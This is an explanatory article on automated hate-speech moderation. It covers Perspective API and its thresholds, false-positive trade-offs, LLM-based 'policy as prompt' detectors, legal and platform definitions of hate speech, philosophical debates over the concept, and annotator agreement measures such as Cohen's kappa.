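# Automated Hate-Speech Moderation: Contested Definitions, Model Bias and the Cost to Free Speech

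## What is automated hate-speech moderation, and why is it criticised?

Automated hate-speech moderation is the use of software to find posts that attack people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and to trigger action against those posts. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and gaming companies rely on it, mostly because their users write far more than staff could read. A detector is any software that judges posts, from a list of banned words to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, report that machine-learning detectors now screen posts first on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data.

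*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, traces how platforms came to rely on automated moderation. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that it had started using AI against violent extremist posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that AI flagged 99 percent of the ISIS and Al Qaeda material Facebook removed, and did so before any person saw it. When the pandemic abruptly reduced the number of human moderators, platforms relied more on the software, and they continued to do so afterwards.

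The best-documented detector is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and will switch off on 31 December 2026. An API is a service that other programs call over the internet. A website sends Perspective a text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world. Jigsaw's team concluded that abuse makes people stop speaking, and that moderation could therefore protect expression as well as restrict it. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

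### One comment, from rule to action

Discourse, which makes forum software, gives an example in its Perspective plug-in guide of a post in which one user tells another that he loves him, with an expletive before the verb. What happens to that post?

Automated moderation starts with a written rule about what to detect. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. Jigsaw paid annotators, people who label texts to train or test a detector, to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten annotators rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Researchers call the label they treat as correct the gold label.

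Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, while the annotators' instructions accepted either. Annotators could therefore label a rude remark toxic even if nobody would leave over it.

Jigsaw trained a model on the labelled comments to associate words and word combinations with labels, and this model produces the score. According to ModsysML, a moderation-software project that reproduces Google's documentation, a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic was labelled 0.6. A score of 0.9 is therefore a prediction that nine in ten readers would object, but it does not measure how strongly they would object. The prediction can also be far off. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*,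 only half of the participants agreed about content that Perspective had scored as 90 percent likely to be toxic. Part of the gap may arise because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample in which half the comments were toxic, which is true of few real comment sections.

A site acts on a score only when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. Discourse's suggested thresholds are 0.85 for asking authors whether they really want to post and 0.9 for flagging a post to moderators. The friendly expletive is flagged at the default settings, but not if the forum's owner switches to Perspective's "severe toxicity" model.

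The site also chooses what happens after a comment is flagged. Coral, a comment system that many newspapers use, has a default threshold of 0.8, according to its guide *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scores above that, its author sees a warning and can rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, Coral keeps it off the page until a moderator, who can see the score, accepts or rejects it. The gaming platform FACEIT used the scores to issue warnings and bans, which users could appeal to a human. According to *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), hate-speech detectors on the largest platforms have removed posts automatically only at very high confidence and sent less certain cases to human reviewers. Platforms can also limit a post's distribution, put a warning screen over it or suspend the account. Jigsaw itself discouraged fully automated moderation,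 saying that models will always make some mistakes.

### Hate speech, toxicity and their neighbours

Perspective's main score measures toxicity, so flagging a friendly expletive does not classify it as hate speech. Toxic comments are rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion, whether or not they target a group. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic, though its exact boundary is disputed. Offensive language is a broader category that includes any swearing or insult. Illegal speech is whatever a country's law forbids, which varies considerably between countries.

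These categories overlap but are not the same. A driver who swears at another driver is offensive and probably toxic, but not hateful. A polite paragraph arguing that members of some religion are unfit to vote attacks a group, but a detector built to find rudeness can easily miss it. Perspective offered a separate score for "identity attack", which comes closer to hate speech. But when Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, they found that some used the toxicity score to study hate speech without mentioning the difference, so statistics about "hate speech online" may actually measure rudeness.

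The toxicity definition has its own weakness, because it relies on a guess about how readers will react. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on their social media feeds when toxic posts were removed. Although some readers leave when a discussion turns nasty, others evidently stay to watch or join in.

Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech are two kinds of legitimate speech that are particularly hard to moderate automatically. Reclaimed slurs are those that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or solidarity. Counter-speech answers or condemns hate speech, often by quoting it. Both can contain the same words as an attack, so telling them apart from one depends on who is speaking, to whom, and in reply to what. Perspective scored each text without this context, so the same slur got the same score whether it was used by a bigot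 or by the person being insulted.

### Two kinds of error

A detector can flag a harmless text (a false positive) or miss a hateful one (a false negative). When a platform acts on false positives, it over-moderates legitimate speech. False negatives lead to under-moderation, where speech that breaks the platform's rules stays up.

Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments in a day and 500 of them are hateful, a prevalence of 5 percent. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

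| Threshold | Hateful comments missed (false negative rate) | Harmless comments flagged (false positive rate) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 of 500 (10%) | 950 of 9,500 (10%) | 32% |
| 0.7 | 150 of 500 (30%) | 285 of 9,500 (3%) | 55% |
| 0.9 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 38 of 9,500 (0.4%) | 84% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 spares more than 900 harmless comments but lets another 250 hateful ones through. Changing the threshold only selects a different row of the table, whereas a better detector would improve every row. Staffing often determines the threshold. The Google documentation that ModsysML reproduces suggests that a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and review the rest, while a publisher with a large team could give extra time to comments between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure. Politics can also influence the choice. In January 2025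 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require "much higher confidence before taking down content", which amounts to raising the threshold.

Precision, in the last column, is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and it can be low. At a threshold of 0.5, the imaginary detector wrongly flags one harmless comment in ten. Yet about two thirds of the comments it flags are harmless, because harmless comments outnumber hateful ones by 19 to 1.

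This is why a bare claim of "accuracy" is nearly worthless here. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 95 percent of these comments. Kayyali warns that a platform could tell a lawmaker its detector is "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures. Critics' numbers also need careful reading. The second part of the EFF series cites leaked Meta documents saying that the company's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77 percent of the deletions were mistaken, a precision of 23 percent, rather than that 77 percent of all nonviolent Arabic posts were deleted. The figure also concerns terrorism, not hate speech. The same documents described many failures to catch hate speech, so a platform can do badly on both kinds of error at once.

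### Three generations of detector

The oldest detectors are word lists, which take a text and return a match or no match. Hash matching does the same for images and videos by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) observe in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, that small alterations are enough to get around such filters. For example, a slur with one letter changed no longer matches the word list.

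Trained classifiers, the second generation, take a text and return a score, often one for each of several categories. Perspective is one of these, and it has changed with the technology. Early work on it treated a comment as an unordered bag of words. Later versions represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and fed these lists into a neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model for many languages that works on characters instead of whole words. In tests on disguised spellings, hateful emoji and comments that switch between languages, it beat strong existing models.

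A trained classifier is never given the platform's written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer them from similarities among the texts that people labelled unsafe. If the platform changes its rules, it has to retrain the classifier. Palla and colleagues add that relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so a model can end up learning from two versions of the rules at once.

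Third-generation systems do receive the rules. In the approach Palla and colleagues named "policy as prompt", a platform gives a language model its moderation rules in ordinary language, together with the text to be judged, and asks it to apply them. The platform can change its policy by editing the rules. Meta's Llama Guard labels a post "safe" or "unsafe", while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also returns the reasoning behind its label.

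Despite this advantage, the older tools remain useful. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform the model, and that the time and computing required would make it hard to run the model on all of a platform's content. OpenAI itself used small, fast classifiers to select texts for closer review. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total computing in some launches. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe a similar division of labour across the industry, with language models reserved for grey areas such as sarcasm. Language models also label training data, summarise evidence for human reviewers and audit past decisions for bias.

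Palla and colleagues note that platforms using policy as prompt often still have to compare a model's verdicts with human labels to check whether it applies a policy as its drafters intended. Small changes to the prompt's format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter the results. Neumann and colleagues add that the model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's if the two conflict.

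Jigsaw is retiring Perspective because of this shift. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has evolved and that there is "less demand for a standalone tool", and it offers no direct help with migration. On the Discourse forum, users who asked what to do next were advised to use a language model. Researchers lose the ability to re-run a decade of measurements, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text. They also point out, fairly, that Jigsaw documented its tool unusually openly and that the volume of criticism does not prove Perspective was worse than rivals nobody can inspect.

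### The critics' argument

Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, reports that the tool helped several sites. FACEIT saw 20 percent fewer toxic messages, and in a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40 percent of users changed their comment after a warning. The *New York Times* opened about a third more articles to comments. These are a vendor's success stories, though the last illustrates how moderation can create room for speech. York and McSherry, who are critics of automated moderation, concede that it can spare human moderators some horrific material.

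Their worry is about what else disappears. They cite a 2025 joint declaration by free-expression officials of the United Nations and three regional bodies, which warns that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship". Behind that warning is an argument with four premises:

1. **The definition is contested.** People, platforms and legislatures draw the boundary of hate speech in different places, and there is no agreed test of who has it right.
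2. **The dispute enters the labels.** Annotators disagree about the same texts for the same reasons. Merging their answers into one gold label hides the disagreement, and the detector learns one side of it as fact.
3. **Models add social bias.** Detectors pick up associations between abuse and the words or dialects of particular groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.
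4. **Scale turns errors into lost speech.** At 500 million requests a day, wrongly flagging one text in a hundred would mean five million mistakes daily, each a comment that some site might hold back, hide or delete.

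## Why is there no settled definition of hate speech?

The United Nations concedes in its 2019 strategy on hate speech that international law does not define the term and that deciding what is hateful is "controversial and disputed". *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights* (Alkiviadou, 2025) collects about a dozen definitions from treaties, courts, platforms and scholars, and no two match. Some of the differences are only in wording, but the drafters also disagree about which groups need protection and whether a judge or moderator should look at the words, the motive or the likely consequences.

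The sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" illustrates most of these disagreements. It contains no slur, threat or swear word. A speaker could mean it as a view about who should be eligible for public office, which many countries already reserve for citizens, or could mean that people born abroad are unfit to govern, whatever their citizenship.

### What the law forbids

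Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The speaker must be urging others towards one of these, not just expressing hatred. Media Defence's *Module 6*, a training text for lawyers, explains that "advocacy" implies intent, so merely passing material on does not qualify.

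That still leaves open how serious the incitement has to be. In October 2012 a group of experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, adopted OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012). OHCHR is the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which had organised the preparatory workshops. The plan proposes six factors for deciding whether speech is a crime:

- the social and political context
- the speaker's position
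- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the words
- how far the words spread
- how likely they are to cause action against the group, and how soon

OHCHR (2022) stresses that a statement has to meet all six, because restrictions on expression are supposed to be exceptional. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human-rights institutions, notes that the plan also recognises less serious speech that might justify civil penalties, and speech that deserves no penalty even though it is intolerant or uncivil.

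The test sentence would rarely be a crime under this treaty. "Immigrants" are not a nationality, a race or a religion, though a court might decide that the word stood for one. The Rabat test is also meant to give different answers for the same words, depending on who says them and in what circumstances. A stranger who posts the sentence under a news story has little reach and will probably cause no harm. The leader of a large party who says it to an angry crowd, days after an attack on an immigrant councillor, is much closer to committing a crime.

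The UN's 2019 strategy uses a far broader working definition, which is not legally binding. It covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. The test sentence probably fits, since it argues for treating immigrants worse than others.

The European Union's Framework Decision of 2008 requires member states to criminalise "public incitement to violence or hatred" against people defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Inciting hatred is enough, even if no discriminatory or violent act is in prospect. Governments may choose to punish only speech that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order, so the crime differs between countries. The test sentence is probably lawful in most of them, though not certainly. In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), the European Court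 of Human Rights, which enforces a separate treaty, upheld the conviction of a Belgian party leader over leaflets attacking immigrants. The judges split four to three, although the leaflets were cruder than the test sentence.

American law has no category of hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017) the Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that American law protects "the thought that we hate". The government can still punish threats and harassment, but it cannot punish an opinion for demeaning a group. The test sentence is political opinion, so it is protected. These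 rulings limit only governments, so platforms can write stricter rules.

### What the platforms forbid

Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the rulebook for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits "direct attacks against people" over a protected characteristic, but does not extend the same protection to ideas or organisations. The rules therefore usually allow attacks on Islam but prohibit attacks on Muslims. They divide attacks into two tiers. Tier 1 includes slurs, comparisons with vermin, wishes for someone's death and accusations that a group's members are violent criminals or sexual predators. Tier 2 includes insults and calls for exclusion, such as denying people "the right to political participation".

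Meta allows the test sentence, even though it looks like a call for political exclusion. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, explains in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) that Meta treats immigration status as a "quasi-protected characteristic" and protects immigrants only from Tier 1 attacks. If the sentence said "Muslims" instead of "immigrants", it would probably break the rules. Meta also treats some words as proxies for protected characteristics where local usage justifies it. If people in a town used "immigrants" to mean one ethnic group, a moderator could remove the original sentence too.

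YouTube's *Hate speech policy* clearly protects the target of the test sentence, because it lists immigration status alongside race and religion. But it is hard to say whether the sentence "promotes violence or hatred", which is what the policy covers. YouTube's examples include dehumanising a group, calling its members inherently inferior and spreading conspiracy theories about them. According to TechRadar's *YouTube bans videos that promote superiority and discrimination*, the company also added a rule against claiming that one group is superior in order to justify excluding another. The test sentence favours exclusion without giving a reason, so a moderator would have to guess it.

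In April 2025, Alkiviadou found that X's rules covered slurs, stereotypes, dehumanisation and hateful imagery. The protected characteristics included national origin and ethnicity but not immigration status, so the sentence would probably stay up unless the surrounding conversation showed that its author meant a particular nationality. X acknowledged that posts can seem hateful "when viewed in isolation" but be harmless in context.

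| Definition | Whom it protects | What the speech must do | The test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20(2) with the Rabat test | National, racial and religious groups | Incite discrimination, hostility or violence, and meet six factors to be a crime | Lawful in most settings |
| UN strategy, 2019 | People attacked for any aspect of who they are | Attack them, or use pejorative or discriminatory language | Probably hate speech |
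| EU Framework Decision, 2008 | Groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin | Publicly incite violence or hatred | Probably lawful, depending on country and speaker |
| US First Amendment law | No list of groups | Aim at imminent lawbreaking and be likely to cause it | Protected |
| Meta | A long list, with partial protection for immigrants | Attack people directly in one of the listed ways | Allowed |
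| YouTube | A long list that includes immigration status | Promote violence or hatred | Unclear |
| X, April 2025 | A long list without immigration status | Use slurs, stereotypes, dehumanisation and the like | Probably allowed |

The sentence most clearly counts as hate speech under the one definition in the table that nobody enforces.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct". It kept the basic definition but made the lists of forbidden statements under it much shorter.

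Meta dropped its bans on describing women as household objects, on calling transgender people "it" and on denying that a protected group exists. Users may now write that they hate or despise a group, which the old rules treated as an expression of contempt. Meta still bans insults about mental illness, except those based on gender or sexual orientation, an exception it justifies by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". Users may also argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and gay people too if the argument is made on religious grounds.

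For immigrants, the main change concerned accusations of crime. Meta moved the less serious ones from Tier 1 to Tier 2, so a user can now write that most migrants are thieves, as the Oversight Board points out, though not that most are murderers. Meta also now states explicitly that people sometimes "call for exclusion or use insulting language" when they discuss immigration, and that its policies allow for this. The test sentence was already permissible before the rewrite, because the policy never covered calls to exclude migrants.

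Meta's old policy justified its rules on the grounds that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline. Meta deleted that sentence and changed enforcement at the same time. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta would stop proactively scanning for "less severe policy violations" and focus its automated systems on problems such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud.

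Very little has changed since. In November 2026 the January 2025 rewrite was still the latest entry in Meta's change log. In April 2025 the Board had made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess the new rules' effect on human rights and remove the word "transgenderism" from them. An appendix to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, published in March 2026, lists both requests as in progress, though Meta had committed only to "assessing feasibility". Meta also says in the appendix that it assessed the risks before making the changes.

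### Which groups, and who decides?

Neither Article 20(2) nor the Framework Decision mentions sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or disability. In 2021 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression argued that states should read sex and gender into the treaty because other parts of it guarantee equality. The European Commission proposed extending the list of EU crimes the same year, but Alkiviadou, a critic of European hate-speech law, reports that the proposal had led to no change by August 2025. She uses the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh's phrase "censorship envy" to describe how, when the law bans insults against one group, members of other groups ask why they must tolerate insults against them.

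For years, platforms responded to that kind of pressure by adding groups to their lists of protected traits. A 2023 study of eight platforms, co-written by Alkiviadou, found that these lists and the lists of forbidden content had both grown substantially. Some platforms have recently shortened their lists. An older version of YouTube's, in Google's *Featured policies*, listed gender identity separately. By March 2026, YouTube had merged several entries into "Sex, Gender, or Sexual Orientation", and gender identity no longer had its own entry.

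Definitions also differ on whether to protect majorities as well as minorities. Mari Matsuda, an American legal scholar, argued in 1989 that racist speech is distinctive because it targets historically oppressed groups. On that view, an insult aimed at white Americans may be nasty but belongs to a different category. Platforms generally protect people from attacks based on race, whether they belong to a majority or a minority. Matsuda's approach takes account of history, but it requires somebody to decide which groups have been oppressed in each country, since a group can be a persecuted minority in one and run the government in another.

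### Words, intent or consequences?

The definitions also differ in what they treat as decisive. Article 20(2) depends heavily on intent. *Brandenburg* requires both intent and likely, imminent harm. Meta mostly goes by wording, with exceptions for satire and for quoting a slur to condemn it.

Wording is much easier for software to check than the other five Rabat factors, because only the content and form of the words can be read directly from a post. Software has to infer intent, and the other four factors depend on facts about the world that a detector may never receive. A company that wanted to apply the Rabat test automatically would have to find those facts elsewhere or do without them.

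Relying on wording causes its own mistakes, however. In April 2026 a Facebook user in Ukraine mocked the public outrage over African migrants and wrote that Ukrainians, let down by decades of bad policy, were "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". Meta's rules list cockroaches as an example of a dehumanising comparison. *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026) reports that Meta's automated systems removed the post and an automated review rejected the appeal. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta's own specialists called the removal an error, because the phrase described what some Ukrainians were doing and not what Ukrainians are like. That distinction is reasonable, but nobody could draw it just by checking the post for listed comparisons.

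People also disagree about how to read a post's wording. Before the 2024 European elections, a German Facebook page posted an image of a blonde woman holding up her hand, with text saying that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Under Meta's rules, calling immigrants sexual predators is a Tier 1 attack only if the accusation applies to more than half of them. The post did not specify "all", "most" or "some". Meta instructs reviewers, in internal guidance that the public cannot read, to leave such posts up when the number is unclear, so it left this one up. A majority of the Oversight Board thought the phrase plainly described immigrants in general and ordered Meta to remove the post, but a minority saw no claim about all or most immigrants.

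The majority then asked Meta to reverse its presumption, so that anyone making such an accusation would have to specify that they meant only some of the group. Meta rejected the idea as likely to restrict legitimate speech, in a June 2025 update to its page *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024). The same disagreement arose in September 2026 in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. In the video, a Scottish councillor appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". The majority read this as an accusation against refugees as a group, while the minority thought the target was the councillor and her supposed opinions.

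### Does it matter who is speaking?

Under the Rabat test, a speaker's authority counts against them, because people are more likely to act on the words of a party leader or a cleric. The Oversight Board's majority used that reasoning in a Polish case that it decided together with the German one. A far-right alliance had used "murzyn", a word for Black people that many Poles consider a slur, in a campaign post that received about 170,000 views. The majority thought the party's reach made the post more dangerous. The minority gave more weight to voters' interest in seeing what a party stands for.

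A speaker's membership of the target group can have the opposite effect. Meta allows people to use slurs about themselves "in an empowering way" if their intention is clear, and X makes a similar allowance for reclaimed slurs. But a rule against demeaning language can also be used against the people it is supposed to protect, as happened in *Matal v. Tam*. The Asian-American members of a band had called themselves The Slants to reclaim an insult, and the trademark office rejected the name as disparaging to people of Asian descent.

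To apply such exceptions, a moderator has to know or guess who the speaker is. An immigrant councillor might post the test sentence to mock people who believe it. If she posted it from an anonymous account, a moderator couldn't distinguish her from them by the text alone.

### A contested concept

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain why some arguments about words never end. He imagined a sport in which the title of champion goes to the team that plays best, not the one that scores most. Some supporters value speed and others technique. All of them can give good reasons, and no referee can settle the matter because they disagree about what counts as playing well. Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice were concepts of this kind. They express a value judgement, have several parts that people can weigh differently,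 and change with circumstances. People who disagree about such a concept also share an original example, which shows that they are arguing about the same thing.

Hate speech fits most of this description. Calling something hate speech condemns it, and people weigh the target, the hostility, the intent and the harm differently. Nazi propaganda could serve as the shared example. The fit is imperfect because Gallie was writing about achievements that people admire. Researchers who build or test detectors often use the word "contested" more loosely. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses it to mean that the concept varies with the community, the speaker, the language and the political system.

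If Gallie's account applies, better drafting will not end the dispute. Some definitions may still be better than others, and a platform can still choose one. But a platform that does so is taking a side, and so is a researcher who trains a detector on that definition.

### Waldron and Strossen

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the best-known argument for having a legal category of hate speech. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he describes a Muslim father walking with his children who comes across a sign telling people not to serve Muslims or let them in. Waldron sees the harm as the loss of what he calls assurance, rather than the offence the family feel. Assurance is the confidence that they can go about their lives as members of society in good standing, without having to wonder how others will treat them. He calls that standing dignity, and argues that hate speech attacks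 it and also lets other bigots know they have company.

This account gives the definition a purpose and separates attacks on people from attacks on their beliefs, but it is less helpful with the test sentence. Telling immigrants that they have no place in government does seem to deny them equal standing. But Waldron also wants the law to allow moderate statements of a view even if it forbids vicious ones. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a majority cannot fairly impose anti-discrimination laws on people it has forbidden to argue against those laws. Waldron replied in part that the basic debate over racial equality is finished, but the debate over immigration clearly continues.

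Nadine Strossen, who led the American Civil Liberties Union from 1991 to 2008, thinks rules against hate speech cannot be enforced fairly. She argues in *HATE* (2018) that words such as "hatred" and "insult" are so vague that officials must rely on their own judgement. Because officials tend to share the majority's prejudices, she expects minorities and dissenters to suffer, and cautious people to avoid saying anything near the line. She has cited a University of Michigan speech code from the late 1980s, under which white students accused Black students of racist speech. A federal court struck the code down in 1989, partly for vagueness. Strossen would punish speech only when, in its context, it directly causes or threatens specific, serious and imminent harm, and would answer the rest with counter-speech.

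Meta's record partly supports Strossen. The presumption that decided the German case appeared only in unpublished guidance, and for many months after a December 2023 update, Meta enforced rules worldwide that users could read only in American English. The Oversight Board, however, found the published rules precise enough to meet the human-rights standard. Its members then disagreed about how to apply them to both posts, which suggests that the standard is not very strict.

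Waldron and Strossen disagree mainly about whether harm can accumulate. A thousand signs might destroy a person's standing even if no single sign would. The Board also split on this. Its majority argued that hateful posts can together drive minorities out of public debate even if none incites violence by itself, and that a company that waits for imminent violence will act too late. The minority called the idea of cumulative harm "so elastic as to depart from requirements of basic causation". If harm does accumulate, a rule that judges each post by its own consequences will miss most of it. But if the minority is right, a rule based on cumulative harm could be used to remove almost any unpleasant remark.

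### Brown's family of meanings

Alexander Brown, a British political and legal theorist, suspects that hate speech has no single definition. In a two-part article, *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017), Brown argues against the "myth of hate", the assumption that hate speech must involve the emotion. Someone can post racist jokes for money or out of boredom, and someone who hates a group may discuss it in measured language. Brown also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. In the same way, "hate speech" covers slurs, group defamation, incitement, genocide denial and more. Brown thinks each of these may do a different kind of harm, and that restricting each may require a different justification.

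Some detector designers have reached a similar view. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) breaks the concept into ten yes-or-no questions, on matters such as dehumanisation, threats and calls for exclusion, and has a language model answer each one separately. Meta's tiers are also, in effect, a list of different wrongs. This approach makes it clearer what people disagree about. They could agree that the test sentence favours political exclusion and contains no slur, but still disagree about whether political exclusion alone is enough to make it hate speech.

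Family resemblance explains how people use a word, but a moderator can't use it to decide where the category ends, because most rude political remarks resemble hate speech in some respect. People would still have to argue about which remarks count. Strossen could reasonably reply that a category whose members share no common feature has no natural limit.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Some posts are clearly hate speech even though the term's boundaries are disputed. The lawyer Roger Kiska therefore goes too far in the most sceptical remark in Alkiviadou's survey, that hate speech seems to be "whatever individuals elect it to be". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which may or may not cover bicycles and roller skates but clearly covers cars. Similarly, a post that calls Jewish people rats is hate speech under the UN's broad definition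 and the rules of all three platforms. It also meets the two conditions that Girón and colleagues found across legal, platform and academic definitions, a protected target and hostile content.

A statement can clearly be hate speech without using crude language. *Lost in Moderation* quotes a calmly worded statement that a person's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and names no race, but hardly anyone would have trouble classifying it as hate speech.

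Some cases are clear, even though others are doubtful. But agreeing that a post is hate speech doesn't settle what to do about it. The post about rats, for example, is protected speech in the United States unless it amounts to a threat or incitement. Doubtful cases also pose a problem for moderation systems that they don't pose for criminal courts, which hear few cases and acquit when in doubt. A detector has to classify every comment it receives, including a great many about immigration, religion and sex, where the doubtful cases are concentrated. Researchers can estimate how many cases are doubtful by asking annotators to label the same texts.

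Strossen's objection is therefore much stronger against broad rules than against narrow ones. A platform could remove only the clear cases and accept that some hateful speech will stay up. This would reduce the problem, but even narrow rules have doubtful cases. Meta, for example, protects immigrants only from its most severe category of attack, and the Oversight Board still split in 2025, and again in 2026, over whether a post fell into that category.

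## Do people agree when they label hate speech?

When several people label the same posts for hate speech, their agreement is usually moderate at best. It tends to be lowest near the line between hateful and merely offensive, where a clear answer matters most for moderation.

### From votes to a gold label

To build a dataset, a research team collects posts, chooses the possible labels, writes instructions and pays people to label the posts. For HateXplain, a 2021 dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive", the gold label is "hate speech", and a detector trained on that label has no information about the disagreement.

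Many labels come from one person rather than a vote. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) describe building a dataset of German TikTok comments about immigration. Six annotators labelled 5,000 comments at a cost of about eight cents per label. At least three people labelled each of the 1,200 comments used to test detectors, but only one labelled each of the 3,800 training comments.

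Majority voting became the default largely because it was convenient. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, explains that the usual training method compares a model's guess with a single correct answer. Training on the split of votes would require changing one line of code, but annotation platforms were already designed to produce single labels, and most researchers kept using them. Jigsaw kept the split for Perspective, but websites still use a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no.

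### Why 85 percent agreement can be poor

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 posts.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| A: not hateful | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A and B agree on 85 posts, but they would often agree even without reading them, because most of the posts are harmless. If A randomly called 18 percent of posts hateful and B randomly called 17 percent hateful, both would say "hateful" about 3 percent of the time (0.18 × 0.17) and "not hateful" about 68 percent of the time (0.82 × 0.83). They would therefore agree on about 71 percent of posts by chance.

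Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 29 points the annotators achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table also shows that the annotators agreed on only 10 of the 25 posts that at least one of them considered hateful.

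Real datasets have the same problem. In 2017, Thomas Davidson and colleagues published about 24,000 tweets and reported 92 percent agreement on their labels. However, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that a majority of annotators called only 5 percent of those tweets hate speech, and all of them did so for just 1.3 percent. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), two annotators agreed on 93 percent of posts when looking for either calls to action or negative evaluations of a group, but kappa was 0.50 for calls to action and 0.73 for negative evaluations.

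Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both extend the idea to more than two annotators. Alpha also handles missing answers and rating scales. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. All these statistics depend on how common each label is, so small differences between datasets mean little.

### Does a definition help?

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether people agree more when they are told what hate speech is. They used hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome to collect 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Six researchers first labelled the tweets themselves, with two judging each tweet. Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.38), even though they knew the definitions in the research literature.

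They then showed 20 tweets to 56 internet users. Of these, 25 saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and showing the definition did not consistently raise it.

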